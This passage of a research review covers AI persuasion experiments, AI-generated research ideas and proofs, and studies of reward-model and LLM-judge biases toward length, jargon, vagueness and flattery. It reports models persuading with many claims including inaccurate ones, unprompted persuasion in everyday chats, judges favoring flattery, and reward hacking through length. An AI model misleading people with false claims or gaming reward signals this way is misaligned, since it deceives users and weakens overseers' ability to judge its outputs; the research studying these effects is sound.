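The number of accurate claims can predict persuasion less well than the total number of claims if inaccurate claims also persuade people. Suppose two persuaders each make 30 claims and are equally persuasive, but 90 percent of one's claims are accurate and only 60 percent of the other's. The total correctly predicts a tie, while the number of accurate claims, 27 against 18, wrongly predicts that the first persuader will be more persuasive.

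These estimates come from only thirteen points, though. By a standard approximation, which treats the conditions as independent, the 95 percent range for *R*² runs from about 0.67 to 0.97 for all claims and from 0.36 to 0.92 for accurate ones. The ranges overlap widely, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.75 is weak evidence on its own. The conditions also differ in more than their number of claims. A more capable model may make more claims and also choose better ones, and the correlation would then reflect both the number of claims and their quality.

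Two further results support the idea that claims matter. When the researchers analyzed individual conversations and controlled for the number of claims, human persuaders trailed the unrestricted AI by only 0.9 points, which was within the margin of error. When they put claims and words into the same statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. This is the best evidence that participants were not just responding to length. But the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, and conversations with more words usually contain more claims, so the analysis can't separate the effects of claims and length as cleanly as an experiment could.

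A confident tone doesn't explain the AI's advantage either. The AI hedged less than the human persuaders but also used fewer intensifying words, and adjusting for both didn't shrink its advantage.

Among the human persuaders too, Hackenburg and colleagues found that groups who made more claims were more persuasive, with an *R*² of 0.89. Conversations in which people reported relying mainly on stories, values or listening were no more persuasive than those in which they reported relying on facts. By contrast, in late 2025, Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that Jillian Fisher, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, considered it an open question why facts made chatbots more persuasive but not people.

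### Feeling informed by false claims

Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion.

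The readers were swayed by specific, checkable statements, which a good answer should contain, rather than by padding, the usual concern. The owner in the coffee example might feel they had learned three things when one of them was wrong.

The feeling of having learned something is also a rough measure. In the fourth experiment, on charitable giving, participants rated the AI above professional canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them, including those about facts, emotions and regret. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. That sense could also explain some of the learning participants reported.

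A count of checkable claims, like FActScore, also takes no account of what the reader already knew.

### Making models more persuasive

The AI's strategy came from a larger project. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 responses from British adults. It defined *information density* as the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made in a conversation. GPT-4o extracted the claims from each message, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. A score above 50 counted as accurate.

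Two paid professional fact-checkers went through 198 messages to check the method, according to the study's 2025 preprint. The model's claim counts correlated with theirs at 0.87, and its accuracy ratings at 0.84. This is good agreement, though all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, and the professionals checked a tiny part of the 466,769 claims.

The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, did worse than those given the simple instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77 but very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from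 0.09 to 0.99.

The most persuasive models and instructions tended to be less accurate. In March 2025, 62 percent of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A reward model chooses the most persuasive reply (Llama 3.1) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
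| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to use made-up information (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The reward model in the second row predicted how much each of at least 12 candidate replies would change the person's mind, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. The share of false claims rose slightly, even though nothing in this procedure rewarded them.

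The last row suggests that falsehood itself didn't make the models persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also found no sign that more inaccurate claims meant more persuasion, after accounting for the total number of claims. So the false claims may be a by-product of producing many factual claims. The test with made-up information is weak, though, because the instruction changed the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

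A lower share of accurate claims can still mean more accurate claims in total. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. At roughly 25 and 10 claims, that is about 15.5 accurate and 9.5 inaccurate claims when told to use information, compared with 7.8 and 2.2 otherwise. People therefore got about twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones. Whether this left them better informed depends on which claims they remembered and how much harm the false ones did.

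In *Language models are persuasive*, Tom Stafford welcomes the finding that models persuade by citing evidence and making arguments rather than by psychological tricks. His reading of how the models persuade is fair, but persuading with evidence is better than trickery only if people can tell good evidence from bad, and the 2026 experiments suggest that they often can't.

Developers may be able to limit a model's power to mislead in ways that readers can't. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that GPT-4o could raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to raise belief.

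Claim counts from older models may already understate how many claims newer models make. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion instructions as the 2025 study and found 2.01 claims per message, up from 0.70. The most obvious explanation is the newer model, but the comparison was not controlled.

### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three explanations that their data can't separate. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

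Older evidence supports the last of these. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who seemed to be using mental shortcuts agreed more with a message with nine arguments than with one with three. But careful readers may also respond to the number of arguments. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people either two or six arguments. Those who expected to discuss the topic later, and so had a reason to think about it, changed their opinions more after reading six. How likable the author seemed made no difference to them.

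Cutting a response should have different effects under the explanations. If people are persuaded mainly by the number of arguments, removing any third of them should weaken the effect. If one or two good arguments produce most of the effect, a shorter response that keeps them should be just as persuasive.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran a similar test with Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant discussed their theory with GPT-4, which argued against it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

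| Version of the AI | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,226 | 26.2 | 10.9 |
| As short as possible | 588 | 17.7 | 13.8 |

A third version had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. It used stories, analogies and emotional appeals instead, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. An LLM rated its rapport with people as highly as the ordinary version's, so friendly, fluent conversation did not make up for the missing evidence and argument.

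The short version had a third fewer claims but was not detectably less persuasive. If each claim added 0.30 points, as in the 2025 study, removing 8.5 claims would have reduced persuasion by about 2.5 points. A reduction of that size is unlikely, because the 95 percent interval for the short version ran from 1.5 points less persuasive than the ordinary version to 6.9 points more. The comparison is rough because the studies measured different beliefs, but it still counts against the idea that every claim adds the same amount, and against a simple rule that more claims are better.

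The short version kept most of the factual argument and mainly cut attempts to build rapport, which helps to explain the result. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the number of facts. To test that properly, researchers would have to vary the number of claims and their relevance separately, and find out which arguments each person had already heard.

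### Beyond the experiments

People who ask an assistant a question may get an argument they didn't expect. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined everyday conversations with five models and found persuasive techniques in nearly all the conversations, even where persuasion wasn't needed. The models relied heavily on logic and numerical evidence, much like the models that Hackenburg and colleagues instructed to persuade.

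Feeling informed doesn't necessarily lead people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.85 with changes in attitude but at −0.16 with changes in behavior. Giving information about an issue was one of the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign a petition. The kind of information seems to matter. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI gave people concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. These people donated on average nearly 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had talked to professional canvassers.

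Most of the change in attitudes also faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

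## Research ideas judged on paper and after being carried out

Most readers in the experiments on trust and persuasion were not experts on the subject. Researchers who review proposals in their own field should be harder to impress. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 79 such researchers rated ideas without knowing the source and judged the AI's ideas more novel than those of human experts. In a second study, other researchers carried out some of the same ideas, and the AI's ideas no longer had an advantage.

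A research proposal is largely advice to try a method because it should work better than existing ones. Metrics that split a text into claims usually leave advice out, but people can test advice by following it.

### Rating the proposals

All the ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models. Forty-nine researchers each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics, such as factuality or safety, for $300 and a chance of a $1,000 bonus. For each proposal, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, wrote another on the same topic. The system looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. All but about 200 of the 4,000 were near-copies of others. For a third group, a researcher running the study picked the best AI ideas by hand.

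Polished writing could have given either the AI or the human proposals an advantage, so the researchers used the same template for every proposal and had a language model rewrite them all in the same style. One of the researchers then checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. But the AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones, and the extra detail may have made the AI's ideas look better thought out.

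On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas that a researcher had picked averaged 5.81. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The human ideas were probably not the experts' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in about the top 43 percent of those they had worked on. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to separate the best quarter of the ideas from the worst, the other half agreed with 56 percent of the verdicts, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 72 percent for papers submitted to a machine learning conference, whose reviewers could see experimental results.

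A proposal's overall score correlated strongly with its scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with its score for feasibility (0.10), so the reviewers gave little weight to whether anyone could do the work.

### Carrying out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Twenty-four of the ideas came from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher chose topics and received a random idea from them, without being told whether a person or the AI had written it. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method.

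Each project produced a short paper and its code. Fifty-eight experts, who also did not know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews. The table compares their average scores with the scores the same ideas had received as proposals.

| | Human ideas: before → after | Change | AI ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.010 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.049 |
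| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.078 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.760 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.052 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.879 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.628 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.976 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Careless work doesn't seem to be the reason. People carrying out AI ideas spent somewhat less time on them (94 hours, compared with 113), but reviewers gave the two groups nearly identical scores for code quality and for how faithfully the projects followed the proposals.

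The human ideas ended up ahead on every score, but that lead is uncertain. It is statistically significant for excitement, effectiveness and overall quality if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence. But the four or five reviews of the same project are not independent, and when each idea counts once, none of the differences is significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better. Neither group did well on the overall scale, where a 4 means "ok but not good enough" for a major AI conference.

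Chance probably explains part of the drop in effectiveness. In the first study, the AI ideas averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness, but the 24 that researchers later carried out averaged 6.0. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.8, compared with 5.1 for all human ideas. If noisy reviews caused these differences, a new panel would have rated the AI ideas about half a point lower and the human ideas about a quarter of a point higher, even if nobody had carried them out. That could account for up to 0.8 of the 1.8-point difference between the AI and human changes in score. Chance explains very little of the drop in novelty, because the 24 AI ideas started with about the same novelty score as AI ideas in general.

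The AI ideas' novelty score fell even though the methods had not changed. The review form defined a novel idea partly as one that brings fresh insights, so a method that turned out to achieve little may have seemed less novel. The second panel could also count papers published up to December 2024 as earlier work, but the same rule applied to the human ideas, which kept their score.

Scores for the proposals barely predicted scores for the finished projects. Depending on the score, the correlation ranged from −0.32 to 0.17 for AI ideas and from −0.08 to 0.21 for human ideas. The −0.32 was for excitement, so AI proposals that reviewers found more exciting tended to become less exciting projects, but with only 24 ideas this could well be chance. Low correlations are also to be expected when reviewers disagree so much, and two panels scoring only the proposals might have differed nearly as much.

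### What reviewers noticed afterwards

Reviewers of a proposal often had to assume that the method would work. One wrote that an AI-generated idea for reducing bias could deserve a place at any conference, but that this was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Once there were results, almost all reviewers took them into account. One gave a low overall score to an AI-generated idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it did not clearly improve on a basic prompt asking for empathy.

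Reviewers also began to notice missing comparisons with earlier methods, heavy computing requirements and results that might not apply elsewhere. They had almost entirely overlooked these problems in the proposals.

Some of the details that made the AI's proposals look thorough were wrong or were dropped when the projects were carried out. One proposal planned to test a method on ethical dilemmas from a dataset that did not exist. Like the false figure for national coffee sales, this detail was specific and new, but wrong. Another proposal, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", included ratings by native speakers and cultural experts, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The person who carried it out replaced those raters with an LLM judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the project for lacking human evaluation.

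Six of the AI ideas, and none of the human ideas, lost a planned human evaluation in this way. The instructions had asked both the people and the AI for projects that someone could finish in three months, so it seems fair to count this against the AI ideas, even though the plans might have worked with a bigger budget. When Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without those six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

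### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so the size of these drops is a poor guide to ideas from today's assistants. Several studies from 2026 cover parts of the same question, but none described here had people carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources.

Two papers compare AI research with human papers and disagree about where the AI falls short. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) examined economics research and attributed 29 percent of the quality gap to execution and the rest to the ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested six models and found that the gap was mainly in execution. Its AI proposals were rated 11 points lower overall than human papers, whether or not they matched a human idea. On execution, proposals that matched a human idea scored 8 points lower than human papers, and those that didn't scored 15 points lower. An automatic novelty score would favor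 the unmatched proposals because they resembled nothing in the human papers.

Reviewers in *IdeaTaste* flagged 86 percent of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39 percent of the human papers. Their ratings may therefore partly reflect their opinion of AI writing. The 2024 study largely avoided this problem by rewriting everything in one style.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, used 26 pairs of ideas to test judgments based on text alone. Each pair contained a version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and being able to look up other papers did not prevent this. Some of those rewrites might have been better ideas, but confirming that would require carrying them out.

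Software can now carry out and test some research ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that language models often produce ideas that look plausible but don't work. Its system wrote the code for a large share of the models' ideas, ran the experiments, and used the results to guide the search for better ideas. Within ten rounds, it found a way to train a small language model in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline. On a second task, which was to improve a model after its initial training, it scored 69.4 percent, compared with 48.0 for a standard method.

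These gains show that a model can contribute useful ideas even if many of its proposals are worthless, as long as something reliably separates the good ones from the rest. The average idea may not have improved. When the researchers instead trained the model with the experimental results as the reward, it began to produce the same few kinds of idea.

### A result that others can check

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose four towns need roads, and the possible roads have these costs:

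| Road | A–B | B–C | A–C | C–D | B–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The cheapest network uses A–B, B–C and C–D, for a total of 7. The unused road A–C could replace only A–B or B–C, and the unused road B–D could replace only B–C or C–D. Each unused road costs more than either road it could replace, so no swap saves money and the network is the cheapest possible.

Finding the tree in a huge network is harder. An algorithm runs in linear time if its running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the network, and it is deterministic if it makes no random choices. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that researchers already had a linear-time algorithm that used random choices. The best proven running time for a deterministic algorithm was extremely close to linear, and closing the gap had been a major open problem for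 decades.

Khanna, Putterman and Song write that the main ideas in their work were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified the work carefully, simplified it and clarified it.

This contribution is much easier to establish than that of a new prompting method. Computer scientists had long agreed on what would count as a solution, so nobody had to rate how exciting the idea was. The proof shows that the algorithm is correct and fast on every network, whereas an experiment covers only the cases tested. The result is also clearly new, because nobody had proved before that a deterministic algorithm could solve the problem in linear time.

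The 43 people in the execution study worked for a total of about 4,400 hours, but their results still could not establish which group of ideas was better. Checking a difficult proof also takes experts' time, but if the proof fails, someone can point to the step that is wrong.

The spanning tree result doesn't show how often AI ideas succeed. The researchers posted it because it worked, while the execution study included ideas drawn at random. The spanning tree result also came from a model more than two years newer, so the two cases differ in more than how easy the ideas were to check.

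Bad writing matters much less when others can check the content. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years, found the AI's proof very hard to follow and said it felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

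But the proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant, but this takes far less work than following the whole argument. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that almost all the proofs OpenAI had published had apparently not yet been understood by any human. Mathematicians could therefore learn that the conjecture was true before they learned why. A clear explanation of the same proof would be very useful to them, even if it proved nothing new.

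## What reward models prefer: the study "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog"

Proofs and experiments can settle few of the questions that people ask an assistant. For the rest, developers use reward models and LLM judges in place of people to judge the answers, so it matters whether these models respond to what a text says or to how it is written. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested them on five features that language models tend to overdo: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

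Long responses usually differ from short ones in other ways, so the researchers tried to change one feature at a time. GPT-4o wrote a response to a question and then rewrote it to add the feature. For length, it was told to make the response longer and change nothing else. But a rewrite may also smooth an awkward sentence, and that might change a reward model's score instead. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the rewrite to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original.

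This works only as well as GPT-4o follows instructions. In the earlier exercise example, the longer version also added a few facts. For structure, the paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing lists should be. That is probably a copying mistake, but if the researchers used that instruction, the result for structure means little.

The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature. Four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the two versions in each pair. The reward models were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human choice. The vagueness questions were about language processing research and needed expertise, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, knowing what the study was testing.

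### Skew and miscalibration

*Skew* is the share of pairs in which a judge chooses the version with the added feature. *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which a reward model and the human majority choose differently.

| Pair | Reward model's choice | People's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Longer | Longer |
| 2 | Longer | Shorter |
| 3 | Longer | Shorter |
| 4 | Shorter | Shorter |
| 5 | Shorter | Longer |

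The model chose the longer version in three of the five pairs, so its skew is 60 percent. People's skew is 40 percent. The choices differ on pairs 2, 3 and 5, so the miscalibration is also 60 percent. In symbols, if *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when the model chooses the version with the feature in pair *i* and 0 otherwise, and *h<sub>i</sub>* is the same for people, then

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

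A model can match people's skew and still be badly miscalibrated. If the model had chosen the shorter version in pair 3, both skews would be 40 percent, but its choices would still differ from people's on pairs 2 and 5.

### Results for the five features

The table gives averages for the four reward models. The last column shows how often a single rater disagreed with the majority of three, calculated from the agreement rates in the paper. It leaves out pairs where people had no clear preference.

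| Feature | Reward models' skew (%) | People's skew (%) | Miscalibration (%) | Single raters against the majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5 | About the same | 12.6 | 19 |
| Length | 60.1 | 33.7 | Under 44 | 28 |
| Vagueness | About 61 | Much lower | Over 50 | 14 |
| Jargon | 47.5 | 20.9 | Over 50 | 23 |
| Flattery | Just below people's | About 50 | 40.6 | 26 |

People chose lists about as often as the reward models did, although the models' 89.5 percent looks like the worst bias. The models even agreed with the majority more often than single raters did. They represented people's taste accurately, whether or not a list is more informative than a paragraph.

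Reward models failed most clearly on vagueness and jargon. They chose the jargon version slightly less than half the time, but more than twice as often as people did. If their choices had been unrelated to people's, they would have disagreed with people on about 49 percent of the jargon pairs. They disagreed on over 50 percent, so their scores on these pairs gave no useful indication of what people wanted.

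To make a response vague, GPT-4o had to cover many aspects of the subject in little detail. One question was how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific version of the response explained how models learn from ambiguous dialogues, while the vague one had eight headings, such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges", with little under each. People preferred the specific version, but the reward models preferred the vague one.

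The result for length is less certain. The average miscalibration across all five features was 39.4 percent, so the figure for length was below 44 percent. That is worse than the 28 percent for single raters, but all three raters made the same choice on only about one length pair in six.

The LLM judges had different weaknesses. They chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people, and they differed most from people on length and vagueness.

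Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with choices. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so people were slightly less likely to choose a response with more of a feature, while the reward model was moderately more likely to. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's, which is true of the size of the correlations but omits their opposite signs.

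### Where the preferences come from

The training data is a likely source of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one of the two responses had a list, the response with the list was chosen 65.5 percent of the time. When only one had jargon, it was chosen 54.4 percent of the time.

A small imbalance like this can have a large effect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 54.4 percent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of only 0.18 points, but a reward model that has learned to add 0.18 points for jargon will score the jargon version higher every time the two versions are otherwise equal. Real reward models also respond to other differences between the versions, so their skews are less extreme than this.

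*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their rewards, suggests, as Lambert does, that raters may take length as a sign of thoroughness. It adds that a reward model has to compress everything raters care about into one number, and that length is much easier to detect than conciseness or relevance.

Imbalance in the data doesn't explain everything, though. Length, vagueness and flattery correlated with people's choices about as strongly in the Skywork sample as in the new pairs. So the training data did not favor these features more than people do, yet the reward models scored long and vague responses too highly.

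Retraining tests more directly whether the data matter. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork comparisons in which neither response had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, and trained the reward models to keep scoring that response lower. This took only 500 to 1,000 new examples per feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

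Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. Miscalibration fell by 3 points for length and rose by 4 or 5 for flattery and structure, but all three changes were within the margin of error.

For length, the reward models' skew dropped by 15 points, but their agreement with people barely improved. They chose the shorter version more often, including in many pairs where people preferred the longer one. This is probably because the response with the added feature was the worse one in every new example. Such examples can teach a model that long responses are bad, but not how to tell a useful extra sentence from a useless one.

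### A reward for length alone

Researchers noticed the preference for length well before 2025. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Long Way to Go* how much of the gain from preference training came from length. They trained a small language model, Llama 7B, with reward models built from three datasets: questions with human ratings (WebGPT), technical questions with user votes (Stack Exchange), and conversations with artificial preferences (RLCD).

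Comparing responses of similar length from before and after training left only 2 percent of the increase in reward on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD, and 53 percent on Stack Exchange. The rest came from writing longer responses.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length. If a response has *n* tokens and the target is *L*, the reward is

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{n}{L} - 1\right|$$

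With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a response scores 1 if it is 156 tokens long and 0.5 if it is 78 or 234 tokens long, regardless of its content. The table shows how often LLM judges preferred each system's responses to those of the model before preference training.

| Method | WebGPT (%) | Stack Exchange (%) | RLCD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a reward model | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Training with a reward for length alone | 56 | 59 | 64 |
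| Longest of eight responses, no training | 48 | 57 | 52 |

The length formula did about as well as the reward models. The last row of the table is evidence that this wasn't just because the judges liked long text. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses gave an average of 141 tokens and no advantage, while training on length gave 118 tokens and a 56 percent win rate. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the training's penalty for drifting too far from the original model was important. If filling space with repetition incurs this penalty, a model may have to write more descriptive text instead. Without the penalty, the length-only model's win rate fell to 53 percent on WebGPT and 51 percent on RLCD, even though its responses were longer.

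Singhal and colleagues also studied how reward models come to prefer longer responses. On most training pairs, the models never became confident about which response was better. The longer response was the preferred one in most of the pairs they did become confident about, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually chosen the longer response. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer response would have been 55.7 percent accurate, and the trained reward model was only 61.5 percent accurate.

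Balancing the data so that long responses won no more often than short ones had mixed results. It worked well on Stack Exchange, where the resulting assistant wrote shorter responses than it had before preference training and still beat the standard version 57 percent of the time. On RLCD, the reward model's scores were still almost as strongly correlated with length as before.

### Length and style controls on leaderboards

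If judges favor long responses, a developer can raise a model's place in a public ranking by making it wordier. Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, ranks models by showing people two anonymous responses to their own prompt and asking which is better. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction called *style control*.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that the ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, with a strength for each model in place of a reward score. Style control adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. With length alone, the probability that model *A* beats model *B* depends on

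$$\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

where the *β*s are the models' strengths, the *L*s are the lengths of their responses, and *γ* is how much voters reward length. Dividing by the total length means that 20 extra tokens count for much more when the other response has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

Suppose two models are equally strong and *γ* is 0.5. One writes the full 120-word coffee response, and the other writes only the 33 words about Harbour Beans and the comparison site. The last term is 0.5 × 87/153 = 0.28, which gives the long response a 57 percent chance of winning. Style control attributes the extra seven percentage points to length and rates the two models equally.

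Length mattered much more than formatting. With the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

In April 2025 Arena added a similar control for emotional tone, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the ranking for search answers went back to the ordinary formula in August 2025 because style had different effects there, which suggests that style control was by then the default for ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two more habits it had found in votes cast during ongoing chats, favoring the response on the left and favoring models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

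Other rankings have similar controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares responses to 805 instructions, has a length-controlled win rate that researchers were still using in 2026.

All of these corrections share a weakness, which Li and colleagues acknowledge. The corrections use votes on responses as the models wrote them, and a response may be long because it contains more useful material. A worked solution to a reasoning problem, for example, is both longer and better than a bare answer. Correcting for length can therefore also remove some of the credit for quality.

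### Do longer responses win because they contain more?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges favor long responses mainly because they carry more information. They divide response quality into *desirability*, which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and *information mass*, which usually grows with length. They measure information mass as conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the response that remains once the instruction is known.

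They tested the idea by giving GPT-4 different instructions for answering the AlpacaEval prompts. In one condition, the response was pasted three times, which tripled its length but left its measured entropy the same. With GPT-4 as the judge, these responses lost to the ordinary ones more often than they won, so length alone did not determine GPT-4's preferences. Responses full of broad, unrelated details, whose entropy was also close to that of ordinary responses, lost more often than they won too.

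When GPT-4 instead had to be concise or detailed, both entropy and win rates rose with the amount of detail. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each version won against GPT-4's ordinary responses.

| Instruction | People as judges | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4 with length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

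People liked the detailed responses almost as much as GPT-4 did, and length control moved the results further from people's choices in every row. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters chose the longer version only a third of the time, but the two studies made responses longer in different ways. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to cover all relevant aspects of the question, while Bharadwaj and colleagues asked for more length and no other change. People seem to like length when it adds new content and dislike it when it doesn't. The reward models in the 2025 study favored longer responses even when the extra length was supposed to add no new content.

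This is good evidence against treating every preference for length as a mistake. The evidence that information causes the preference is weaker. Length, entropy and detail all increased together in the main comparison, so it can't show which of them the judges responded to. Desirability is also hard to separate from the judge's choice, because Hu and colleagues define it as the probability that the judge will accept the response. If a response with high entropy loses, one can always say that it was undesirable.

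Hu and colleagues calculated entropy with a formula from quantum mechanics instead of adding up the surprisal of each word. Applied to text, the formula measures how varied the text's numerical representations are, which explains why pasting a response three times made no difference. But like other entropy scores, it doesn't account for whether a response is true or what the user already knows, and a response that covers eight vague topics might well score higher than one that explains a single topic.

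In one example from the paper, the question was whether a tweet calling someone an idiot was offensive. One response discussed context and nuance for more than 575 words. GPT-4 preferred it to a much shorter answer, but people preferred the short one. Hu and colleagues say that the excessive length raised the information mass and inflated the apparent quality. If so, information mass can increase without giving the reader anything useful, so it is not the same as informational contribution.

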